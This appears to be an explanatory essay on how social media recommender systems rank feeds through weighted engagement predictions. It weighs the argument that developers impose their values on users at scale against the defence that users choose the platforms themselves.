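# How well-intentioned developers impose values on users by optimising at scale

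## How a feed's ranking formula comes to carry values

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees. Recommender systems rank the feeds on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, the next videos on YouTube and the products on Amazon. Their developers need a target that a computer can measure. They may choose it with the best intentions, but the system then uses it to rank what every user sees. Critics object that developers have chosen the wrong target. They also object that users did not choose the target and cannot easily avoid it, and this second objection would hold even if the target were good.

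Early social media feeds were chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user followed with the newest first. According to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, such feeds scale badly, because the volume of posts grows while the reader's free time does not, and anyone who wants a wide audience floods the service with posts to stay at the top. A chronological feed therefore has its own bias, towards whoever posted last and most often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, which means the order of posts largely determines which ones people read.

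### From billions of items to one screen

Platforms keep many details private, but the broad design is much the same everywhere. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough program then gathers candidates, the few hundred or few thousand items that might interest the user. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. X gathers about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the "For You" feed, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the feed through X's published code.

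Platforms then have to order the candidates. A hundred items can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways, a number that testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) compares with the smaller number of atoms in the universe. Platforms can't compare every possible feed, so they start by scoring each item separately and sorting by score.

That number is based on predictions from a machine-learning model, which estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share, linger over or hide each candidate post. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that these estimates come from what similar users did when they saw similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things in the past. The individual predictions are not very good. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little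 over 5%. The predictions are accurate in aggregate, over very many people and posts.

### The weighted score

The platform then adds the predictions together. In its simplest form the score of an item is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action, and each w is a weight, the number of points that action is worth. This is engagement-based ranking: ordering items by predicted clicks, watch time, replies, shares and similar behaviour. The documentation that X (2026) published in May lists fifteen such actions, from liking a post to reporting it. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights.

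In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) describe predicting how users will react (the p's) as a forecasting task, and deciding what each reaction is worth (the w's) as a judgement made by the platform. Data on replies can show that a forecast was wrong, but no amount of it can establish that a reply is worth five likes.

Two posts are competing for the top of one user's feed. One is meant to start an argument about a new cycle lane, and the other explains how to claim a refund for a cancelled train. The numbers in this example are invented.

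| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score if a reply is worth 1 | Score if a reply is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Useful post | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

A like is worth 1 point and a share 2. If a reply is also worth 1, the quarrelsome post scores 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.13 and the refund advice scores 0.12 + 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.19, so the advice comes first. Then the team decides that the product should be about conversation rather than passive scrolling, and raises the reply weight to 5. The quarrelsome post now scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37 and the advice 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.23, so the order reverses, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 2.2, and any higher weight puts the quarrelsome post first, whether or not anyone on the team intended to promote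 quarrels.

A colleague might object that some people will hate the quarrel, and add a term for "not interested" with a weight of −10. If the predicted chance of that reaction is 0.02 for the quarrel and 0.002 for the advice, the scores become 0.17 and 0.21, and the advice ranks first again. Each of the three formulas is defensible. Choosing among them means deciding whether conversation matters more than usefulness, and how much one person's annoyance should count against another's enjoyment.

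Real weights change in much the same way. Twitter's 2023 formula gave 13.5 points for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5, as Li and Gao note. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has confirmed that the site once favoured replies and said that it no longer does, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Copying a link to a post counts forty times as much as liking it in the August weights, as Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X's 2025 release left out the weights, so Bekavac and Mayer could often tell what a component did but not how much effect it had.

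In the invented example, replies are a sign of a quarrel, but Li and Gao class them as slow, thoughtful reactions and likes as quick ones. They have some evidence for this. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 46% of the engagement on posts linking to credible sources and 33% on posts linking to unreliable ones. Even so, when they simulated X's system, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two groups and sometimes widened it. They blame this on adding the predictions together, because enough predicted likes can always make up for missing replies. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did narrow the gap. They did not test the rule on live users, but the result suggests that the form of the formula is as much a choice as the weights.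 Another possible form is bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved of by people who usually disagree.

Choosing which user actions a ranking formula counts is also a value judgment. Twitter's 2023 formula seems to have ignored whether a user would pause over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this, arguing that people cannot help staring at trash they would never choose to share. By May 2026, X's list of predicted actions included pausing.

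### What else goes into the ranking

Thorburn and colleagues are firm that no large platform optimises for engagement alone. Their sample formula, which Brown (2026) reproduces in *Recommended Selves*, awards 1 point for a predicted like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share. It then subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. These deductions also require judgement, because someone has to define low-quality news and decide to penalise it less than clickbait.

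After scoring posts, the platform re-ranks them, adjusting the list as a whole. Ten posts by one author may all score highly, but few people want to read ten in a row, so X lowers the scores of posts by an author who keeps appearing. YouTube has tried limiting how many similar videos can appear close together. Such steps can serve engagement rather than sacrifice it for a nobler aim. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) observes that platforms may value variety because a lack of it undermines engagement in the long run.

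Before adopting a change, a platform usually runs an A/B test. Engineers randomly assign a small share of users to the new formula and leave a comparable group on the old one. After some days or weeks, they compare the groups on measures such as time spent, posts shared, complaints filed and how many people came back. Because the assignment was random, the formula probably caused any difference too large to be luck. This is a very good way to find out whether raising the reply weight brings people back more often, but it can't show whether bringing people back is the right goal. A short test will also miss harms that build up slowly or fall on people outside the test. Some companies go further and have software search for the weights that maximise a single overriding measure, such as retention. The software then sets the reply weight, but people still choose the measure it maximises.

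### Proxies and preferences

A system's objective function is the quantity its developers build it to maximise. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* calls it "the machine translation of a human goal", but the translation leaves out much of the goal. A company may want satisfied users, steady advertising income and perhaps a healthier public debate. A program that must choose a post for one person in a fraction of a second cannot use these goals directly, because nobody can measure what a single post does to a person's satisfaction with life. Developers can measure clicks and replies immediately for every post, so they use engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure.

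Using behaviour as the proxy assumes that what people do shows what they want. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. Platforms do sometimes ask. Facebook has for years surveyed a panel of thousands of people about which content they found most meaningful, and used the answers to train its models. But behaviour produces far more data. By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, at twenty seconds a video and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. The record also arrives instantly and requires no effort from the user. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) write in *Agentic AI* that engineers also favoured behaviour because it avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, on which one person's four stars are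 another's three, and because it reflects what people do rather than what they say they do.

Inferring what users want from their behaviour is unreliable because the same action can reflect many states of mind. Brown imagines watching a video for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos and want more, or he might have found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched because he hated it, or stopped scrolling to listen to his spouse. The system records the same twelve seconds in every case. The economist Amartya Sen made the general objection in the 1970s that observed choices alone do not reveal a person's preferences, and that we need other sources, including introspection and discussion. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds that the feed itself partly produces the behaviour. People react to what the system shows them, their reactions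 become its training data, and the data shape what it shows them next.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. This can happen without any cheating. For example, a system may rank videos by completion, as a sign that viewers liked them. Very short videos are easier to finish, so the system will tend to favour them whether or not viewers like them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers this as a possible reason why clips of under fifteen seconds stayed dominant on TikTok after the company dropped its limit on length. The people who make the content then adapt to the measure. Advertisers found that pictures of earwax and toenail fungus attract clicks. Hardly anyone clicks on advertisements, so a few morbidly curious people were enough to make the pictures a success, and the click counts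 did not include the many people who were repelled.

Developers know all this and keep patching their ranking formulas. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of X's public code, Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply. According to the label's description, predicted replies to these posts don't count in the ranking, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched this exclusion on.

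### How one team's setting reaches millions

A newspaper editor also decides what readers see first, has values, and makes mistakes. A ranking formula differs in reach, because a team sets a weight once and the software applies it every time anyone opens the feed. The weight is a default, so it applies unless the user changes it, and a user who has never heard of the reply weight won't change it. Between August and early December 2026, by Mick's count, X moved its weight for "not interested" in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72. He noticed because he reads every release of the code, while most users would at most have noticed that their feeds were a little different.

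Small changes to settings can have large effects once posts spread from person to person. In a simplified simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold.

A person who changes the default does not escape its influence entirely, because other people still write for the default. The same essay reports that American politicians became less civil online as they found that incivility got attention. Their posts are just as uncivil for a reader who has switched to a chronological feed.

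Gamba and colleagues call the choice of a metric "a political choice embedded in a loss function" (a loss function is an objective function to be minimised rather than maximised). For example, when Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, its staff set the weights by hand. The company asked its survey panel which posts were meaningful, but did not ask users whether that was the right thing to measure. The Partnership on AI essay warns that this risks paternalism, however good the intentions, but concedes that it is unclear what asking billions of people which metric they prefer would mean in practice.

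## The charge that well-meaning builders choose for everyone

In *System Error* (2021), philosopher Rob Reich, computer scientist Mehran Sahami and political scientist Jeremy Weinstein combine the complaints about the target and about who chose it into one charge against the technology industry. They mostly blame a habit of mind rather than malice. Computer science courses train students to find the optimal solution to a problem stated in terms a computer can handle, and some graduates treat the rest of life the same way. *SYSTEM_ERROR_OPTIMIND* (2022), a reader's notes on the book, quotes its description of the "core issue", which is that well-intentioned optimisers fail to measure all that is meaningful and then, at great scale, "impose their values and decisions on the rest of us".

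Their opening example is Soylent, a meal-replacement powder. Rob Rhinehart, a software engineer, developed it after deciding in 2013 that buying, cooking and clearing up after food was an inefficient way to feed himself. Soylent supplies nutrients cheaply and quickly, but leaves out the taste, company and traditions that make most people care about meals. Reich and his co-authors do not object to anyone buying it, but they worry about the same approach being applied to things people cannot avoid.

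### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Efficiency is only as good as the goal it serves.
2. Builders pursue what they can measure, and the measure displaces what is meaningful.
3. Even real success at one goal can damage other things that people value.
4. Once a product reaches great scale, its builders' choices among those values bind everyone else.
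5. In a democracy, choices that bind everyone should not belong to a few builders.

It follows that builders who make such choices alone do something wrong, even if they mean well.

Few people would deny that the value of efficiency depends on its goal. In an adaptation of their first chapter in Time, the three professors point to cases where people prefer to go slowly, such as speed bumps near schools and juries that take their time. An engineer could reply that a speed bump is a very efficient way to keep children alive, and that such cases only show somebody described the goal too narrowly. The engineer would then accept that the goal matters, but would also be assuming that builders can describe their goals well enough to optimise for them.

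### When a measure displaces its goal

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth works out when this assumption fails, using a simple model in which several things matter, resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of what matters. In one example, the true value of a situation is happiness plus beauty, x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises happiness alone. The table starts with both at 3 and assumes that the optimiser reduces beauty only when it must to raise happiness further.

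| | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Happiness starts to crowd out beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Happiness reaches its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy works well, and true value comes close to its maximum of 6.64. After that, every gain in happiness takes resources away from beauty, and the last quarter-point of happiness lowers beauty by two points.

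Starting from 2 of each, however, the same single-minded pursuit raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Maximising a crude measure can therefore be better than doing nothing. Neth shows that it eventually does harm if the measure leaves out something people now have, and losing that thing completely would make things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. Most of what people care about seems to fit that description. But the result applies to a fixed measure pushed as far as it will go, and it does not establish when the harm will begin. Neth advises stopping when things are visibly getting worse and building a better measure, which is roughly what platforms do when they patch their ranking formulas. The claim that measures displace meaning therefore holds as a warning about pushing one measure too far, but it is too strong as a general law.

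Reich and his co-authors take their main example of a bad proxy from Facebook. They argue that the company wanted to connect people and reduced this aim to increasing the number of people on the platform. They quote "The Ugly", an internal memo that Facebook vice-president Andrew Bosworth wrote in June 2016. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) printed it in full. Bosworth wrote that anything that let Facebook connect more people more often was "*de facto* good". He accepted that someone might die because of bullying on the platform, and that terrorists might use it to coordinate an attack.

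The full text supports the charge of a bad proxy less well than the extracts do. Bosworth also wrote that in almost all its other work the company had to justify its metrics and make sure they weren't missing a bigger picture. He knew metrics could mislead, but he exempted growth as perhaps the one area where they could be trusted. He also listed the possible harms. This looks more like a decision to rank one value above others than a failure to notice them.

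The memo's value as evidence is also open to dispute. When it leaked in 2018, Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a debate. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it. Their statements make the memo weak evidence of what Facebook's leaders believed, but it is better evidence of what the company did. Morris (2018), in *Facebook employees are reportedly deleting controversial internal messages*, points to Bosworth's phrase about "questionable contact importing practices", which is hard to explain as provocation. The public had just learned that Facebook had been collecting detailed call logs from many of its users.

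### Success that other people pay for

In the book, a "success disaster" is harm that results from achieving a goal. The example in Time is factory farming. Producers wanted more meat sooner, and they succeeded. Farmers now raise a chicken for slaughter in 35 days, down from 55, and kill an estimated 50 billion a year. The resulting harms are methane emissions, heart disease and a greater risk that a virus will pass from animals to people and start a pandemic.

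In Neth's model, a success disaster looks the same as a bad proxy because in both cases the optimiser ignores something of value. But if more users did not mean more human connection, Facebook fell short of its own aim, and better measurement would help it see the mistake. A poultry company can fully achieve its aim while harming other people, so it may have made no mistake by its own standards.

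A success disaster also doesn't show that the goal was wrong on balance. Cheap meat benefits people on low incomes, and someone has to weigh that benefit against the harm to the climate and the risk of disease. Reich and his co-authors accept that such conflicts involve trade-offs with no clean solution, so their argument is ultimately about who makes the trade-offs, and for whom.

### What turns influence into imposition

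Someone who dislikes Soylent can easily eat something else, but someone who dislikes Facebook's feed has a harder time leaving. Much of what Facebook offers is other people, and anyone who leaves alone gives up contact with the friends who stay. Bosworth wrote in the memo that nothing made Facebook as valuable as having your friends on it, and that the products that win are the ones everyone uses, which are not necessarily the best.

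In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), Reich compared telling critics to delete Facebook with telling people who complain about potholes to stop driving. The comparison exaggerates a little, since social networks have competitors and a city has only one set of roads. But leaving doesn't fully protect people either. Sahami told Stanford News in *We all have the power to shape the future of technology* that people who never use social media still live with the effects of the misinformation everyone else receives.

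Scale alone does not amount to imposition. A best-selling novelist can influence millions of readers without imposing anything on them, and a landlord can impose a great deal on a single tenant. Scale matters because it makes a network hard to leave and spreads its effects to people outside it. The fourth premise should therefore be that builders impose an objective to the extent that the people it affects had no say in it and would find it hard to escape. By this measure, a setting that users can change from the top of the feed is less of an imposition than one that is five screens down, which was Sahami's complaint about privacy controls.

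Technology can also change what a rule means without anyone rewriting it. The Time adaptation describes a hypothetical car that issues a ticket every time its driver exceeds the speed limit, and a warrant for the driver's arrest after enough tickets. The speed limit stays the same, but drivers lose the freedom to exceed it when they judge a trip to hospital urgent, and they lose their privacy because the car constantly monitors them.

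DoNotPay, an app by the Stanford graduate Joshua Browder, weakens parking enforcement by making tickets almost effortless to contest. Browder calls parking tickets a tax on the most vulnerable. Reich and colleagues object that tickets also keep fire hydrants and disabled bays clear, and that the app spreads Browder's view of them from city to city. In a hostile review, *Reboot Required*, the Washington Free Beacon replies that DoNotPay gives citizens some power in an opaque and often infuriating process. This is true of the app's users, who chose it freely. Any imposition falls on disabled drivers who find their bays occupied, and only where the app has helped people escape tickets they deserved.

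### A wrong objective and an imposed one

A person can pursue the wrong objective without anyone imposing it on them. Suppose someone buys a step counter to get healthier, then gives up swimming because it adds no steps. They are now pursuing steps instead of health, but they chose the device and can take it off.

Developers can also impose an objective on users when the objective isn't wrong. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that neither the company nor the police can read them. Reich told Stanford HAI that this builds in privacy and leaves out competing values such as national security. Even if privacy should take priority, the company has settled the question for people who would have struck the balance differently, including people who don't use WhatsApp but could be victims of a crime planned on it.

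Critics of engagement-based ranking usually complain both that it harms users and that users did not choose it. Combining the complaints obscures how different the remedies are. If a platform found a formula that made every user wiser and happier, it would still be imposing that formula on users who had not chosen it. If users studied engagement-based ranking, voted for it and could leave at any time, it would no longer be imposed on them, but it would still do whatever harm it does now.

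### The case for deciding together

The last premise is a claim about legitimacy, or what makes a use of power rightful. Reich describes a Silicon Valley dinner where founders, investors and researchers discussed creating a new state to maximise scientific and technical progress. When he asked whether it would be a democracy, the quick answer, according to Time, was that it would need "a beneficent technocrat in charge" because democracy is too slow. One dinner remark shows little about engineers in general, but it is a clear example of the opposing view, that voting on a goal wastes time if the goal is beyond dispute.

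Reich answers in the Stanford HAI interview that democratic institutions exist to referee fairly between citizens who disagree about how to live, and that democracy was never meant to optimise anything. On this view, the dinner guests' first mistake, made before they considered efficiency, was to assume that everyone already shared their goal.

Reviewers have attacked this part of the book more than any other. The Washington Free Beacon review argues that it replaces one set of experts with another, and that regulators can optimise as mindlessly as engineers. Its example is a California law on the status of Uber and Lyft drivers, which a legislator championed despite an outcry from workers it affected. The Wall Street Journal's *After the Disruption* (2021) calls most of the proposed remedies too "high-minded and general" to be likely to work. These objections show that public decisions can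 go badly when they pursue the wrong objectives, but not that a company is entitled to decide instead.

*SYSTEM_ERROR_OPTIMIND* raises a more awkward problem. No democracy could have judged the value of the internet in the early 1990s, when most people had never heard of email. People may need to see a technology at scale before they know what they think of it. This is a good argument against requiring public approval in advance, but a weaker one against correcting a technology later. Waiting also has drawbacks, though.

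### Bridges and browsers

Forty years before *System Error*, the political theorist Langdon Winner compared new technologies to laws in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), because both set a framework for public life that can last for generations. Societies have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix the early choices in place. A ranking weight is much easier to change than a motorway, but the audiences, careers and advertising businesses built around ranked feeds are harder to change.

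Winner's most famous example concerns Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and roads. According to Winner, Moses made about two hundred bridges on Long Island too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beach. Joerges (1999) rejects the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*. American parkways already excluded buses and other commercial vehicles, other routes led to the beaches, and the evidence about Moses's motive comes from two interviews in one biography. Even if it were true, the story would be a poor guide to well-meaning builders because it is about malice.

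The computer scientist Batya Friedman turned the same concern into a method called value-sensitive design. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. They ask designers to identify the values a system affects, study the people concerned, and examine which values the technology helps or hinders. Those people include "indirect stakeholders", who never use the system but are affected by it. When researchers tested a live video view of a public plaza as a substitute for an office window, they also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza, because the screen showed passers-by without their knowledge.

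Friedman's group also examined how web browsers handled cookies, the small files websites store on a visitor's computer. In 1999, as in 1995, the leading browsers accepted every cookie by default and didn't tell new users. The group built a version that listed cookies in a sidebar as they arrived. While testing it, they added a requirement that it distract users as little as possible, because people who are constantly asked for consent may start agreeing without thinking. Developers who try to avoid imposing their values by asking users about everything will face the same problem.

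The method can make a wrong objective less likely, but it does not settle who should choose the objective. UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how a city will grow under different policies, let residents pick the measures they cared about, from commuting time to open space. Yet its developers decided for themselves that the program should support fairness, accountability and democracy, attractive as those values are. Friedman asks "Whose values?" in the 1997 collection *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, and even careful designers have to answer that question.

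### If no design is neutral

Every design favours something, so a company might reasonably ask what it was supposed to do instead. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, make this point with a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could put the healthiest food first, arrange the dishes at random, lead with whatever is most fattening, or try to offer what customers would have chosen on their own. The last option may be impossible, though it sounds the most respectful, because people whose choices depend on the order may have no settled preference for the director to follow. Since the food has to go in some order, Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director cannot avoid steering people and should steer them well.

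The argument that somebody must decide is a good answer to anyone who demands a neutral feed, since even chronological order has its bias. But it does little to answer the complaint about imposition, because it still matters who decides and whether they are impartial. An essay in Cato Unbound adds that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a framing that encourages readers to stop asking whether anyone should be steering them.

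Sunstein and Thaler also set conditions that many feeds would struggle to meet. They want planners to aim at the welfare of the people choosing, and they insist that people remain free to opt out, with very little effort in the most cautious schemes. A cafeteria customer who wants cake can see it at the end of the counter and walk over, but a user of a feed cannot see the thousands of posts the system passed over, or what another formula would have put first. Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to discipline a cafeteria that serves healthy but terrible food. Competition disciplines a feed less well when all of a user's friends are on the same platform.

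### What good intentions excuse

Some critics think profit explains the harm better than honest error does. But if the builders meant well, their intentions could make the act itself less wrong, or only make them less blameworthy for it.

Two of Winner's other cases are more useful here than the bridges. Designers of buses, buildings and pavements shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect, and the case for a remedy did not depend on proving malice. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton but was so expensive that only large farms could use it. Two scholars who studied the dispute over the harvester cleared its developers of any wish to concentrate the industry. Yet the number of tomato growers in California fell from about four thousand in the early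 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Reich and colleagues describe a recruitment system that Amazon began to build in 2014, which marked down résumés containing the word "women" because it had learned from past hiring decisions. Amazon had not set out to discriminate, and it scrapped the system when it could not rule out every bias. Its good faith counts in its favour, but an applicant the system turned down would have lost the job whatever Amazon intended.

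Good intentions do little to excuse imposing an objective on users, since the charge is aimed at beneficent technocrats, who mean well by definition. Good intentions may even make matters worse, because someone who is sure a goal is good has less reason to ask others about it.

Intentions still matter. Deliberate exclusion insults people as well as harming them, as it would have on Long Island if Winner's story were true. Intentions also help predict what a builder will do next, because one who caused harm by mistake is more likely to stop when someone points it out. The excuse that the harm was unintended therefore weakens as builders learn more. From June 2016, nobody at Facebook who had read Bosworth's memo could say they had never considered these harms.

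## The defence that users choose for themselves

A developer who knew about the possible harms can still answer that nobody has to use the product. People choose to join a platform and return to it every day, and they can delete their accounts whenever they like. On this view, users have accepted the developer's offer, so nobody has imposed anything on them.

Facebook's executives have argued this in print. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then the company's vice-president of global affairs, complained in *You and the Algorithm* (2021) that critics portray users as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". He argued that personalised services had let people reach others on an unprecedented scale and had given millions of small businesses tools that only large ones used to have. Personalised advertising made all this free to users. City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends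 Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quotes him telling people to look at themselves in the mirror, rather than take "false comfort" in the idea that machines had manipulated them. He was still calling the charges overblown in September 2025, when Intelligence Squared hosted him.

### Behaviour as evidence

Mark Zuckerberg gave the economic version of the defence in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media addicts and harms children. Sentinel Colorado reported that he believed in the "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal milestones that had the average user's daily time on Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends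 Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*.

The defence that users choose for themselves is an argument from revealed preference, and it has real strengths. People can say in a survey that they want more foreign news without giving anything up, but someone who spends an hour of the evening on a feed gives up whatever else they could have done with that time. A critic who thinks the hour was wasted usually knows very little about that person's life.

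*Maybe social media can't be fixed* (mdmakowsky, 2026), an economist's blog post, reaches a similar conclusion with regret. It discusses mobs of hostile accounts on Bluesky, a rival to X, and lists designs that might stop them, such as requiring a school or work email address or closing threads to strangers. But mdmakowsky suspects that anonymity and mobbing persist "because the customer wants it". The people these mobs attack are customers too, and presumably don't want it, so heavy use of a feature can conceal a conflict between users.

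Other economists have estimated the monetary value of what users get. Nieman Lab's *Would you pay to be able to quit TikTok and Instagram?* (2024) cites a 2019 estimate that valued Facebook at $40 to $50 a month for consumers in the United States. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, discusses a larger figure from the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to give it up for a month. The median answer was $100. Among those who then spent a month away, the median for another month was still about $86. Allcott and colleagues concluded that Facebook generates "enormous flows of consumer surplus", meaning benefits beyond what users pay.

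Sunstein doubts that such prices measure well-being. In his national survey, the median Facebook user wanted $99 a month to stop using Facebook but would pay only $5 a month to use it. People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but often about twice as much, not twenty times. Some low answers may be protests against being charged for something that was always free. Some high ones may come from people who did not consider what else the money could buy.

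### What personalisation is worth at Netflix

Defenders also argue that ranking is itself a service. Nobody can look through thousands of items, so software that predicts a user's tastes saves a lot of searching. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference such software makes at Netflix. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

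They used the viewing records of about 2 million American users over 35 days in February and March 2025, when the catalogue held roughly 7,000 titles. In their model, each user picks one title a day or watches nothing. The appeal of a title is the sum of three parts:

appeal = fit with the user's tastes + bonus for being recommended + chance

The model infers tastes from what the user has already watched. The bonus depends on the title and how prominently it appears on the homepage. The bonus is hard to separate from tastes because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to watch them anyway. To separate the two, the researchers used the fact that the recommender system varies some recommendations at random in order to learn, so people with similar histories see somewhat different pages. They checked the model against a five-week experiment that showed each of eight groups of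 about a million users more of some categories and less of others. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

The researchers then simulated replacing the current system with simpler ones. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration is higher when more of the viewing goes to a few titles.

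| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| A basic version of Netflix's approach of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Personalisation therefore does more than push everyone towards the same hits. The researchers also compared a user's chance of watching a title Netflix had recommended to them with an average user's chance of watching it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap arose because Netflix had picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 42% because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than others would have. Only 7% came from the effect a recommendation has on anybody. This is good evidence that recommendations don't simply control what people watch, although recommending a title to an average user still roughly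 tripled their chance of watching it.

Engagement and variety tend to go with long-term satisfaction and subscriber retention, and Zielnicki and colleagues say that retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. But they decline to make precise claims about the value to users, because different mechanisms could produce the same increase in viewing. Engagement can rise because a recommendation leads someone to a film they love or because it keeps them up until two in the morning.

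Netflix is also a favourable case for the defence. Unlike users of a free social network, its customers pay every month, which is some sign that they value it, and they can cancel without losing touch with anyone.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Andrew Bosworth, who wrote the 2016 memo on growth, argued against it in a later memo reported by SiliconANGLE (2020). He thought comparing Facebook to nicotine was offensive to nicotine addicts, but he accepted a comparison to sugar. "Each of us must take responsibility for ourselves," he wrote. He wrote that if he wanted to eat sugar and die early, that was a valid position.

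A serious argument for this defence is that anyone who rebuilds a feed around what users "really" want has to decide what that is, and so imposes another objective on millions of people who never asked for it. The reformer may also have worse information than the platform, which at least has a record of what each user does.

The comparison with food works less well in other respects. Bosworth's grandfather presumably knew he was eating bacon, and his breakfast did not change what his neighbours ate. The defence also assumes that users are adults who can stop. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles court that he did not accept that social media can be clinically addictive (Ortutay, 2026). Even if he is right, people can have a habit they regret without being clinically addicted.

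Not every reform is paternalistic. A company that tells users what its feed optimises for, or lets them turn the ranking off, does not overrule anyone. The charge of paternalism is strongest against reformers who would choose a better objective for users without letting them opt out.

### When use counts as consent

Using a feed counts as consent to its ranking only if users know roughly what it optimises for, can reverse their choice, and have a real alternative. A passenger who takes the only bus into town, for example, hasn't approved the timetable by doing so. Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

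Feeds do worst at giving users the knowledge they need to choose. A user need not know how much weight a feed gives to replies, just as a patient need not know the chemistry of a drug, but should know what the company is trying to increase. Clegg conceded that the systems were opaque and that people would become comfortable with them only if they had more visibility and control. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, experts know a good deal about how these systems work, but that knowledge is not widely accessible. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley’s Myth of the Empowered User* goes further and rejects Clegg's picture of users as rational people making informed decisions.

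Even Congress has had difficulty finding out what a platform optimises for. Zuckerberg had told a hearing that Instagram did not give employees goals for increasing the time people spent on it. At the trial, the plaintiff's lawyer produced internal documents that seemed to contradict him. Zuckerberg answered that the company once had such goals but had deliberately moved away from them. An ordinary user could hardly have known when the company had these goals. X is more open because it publishes its weights, though few users will read them.

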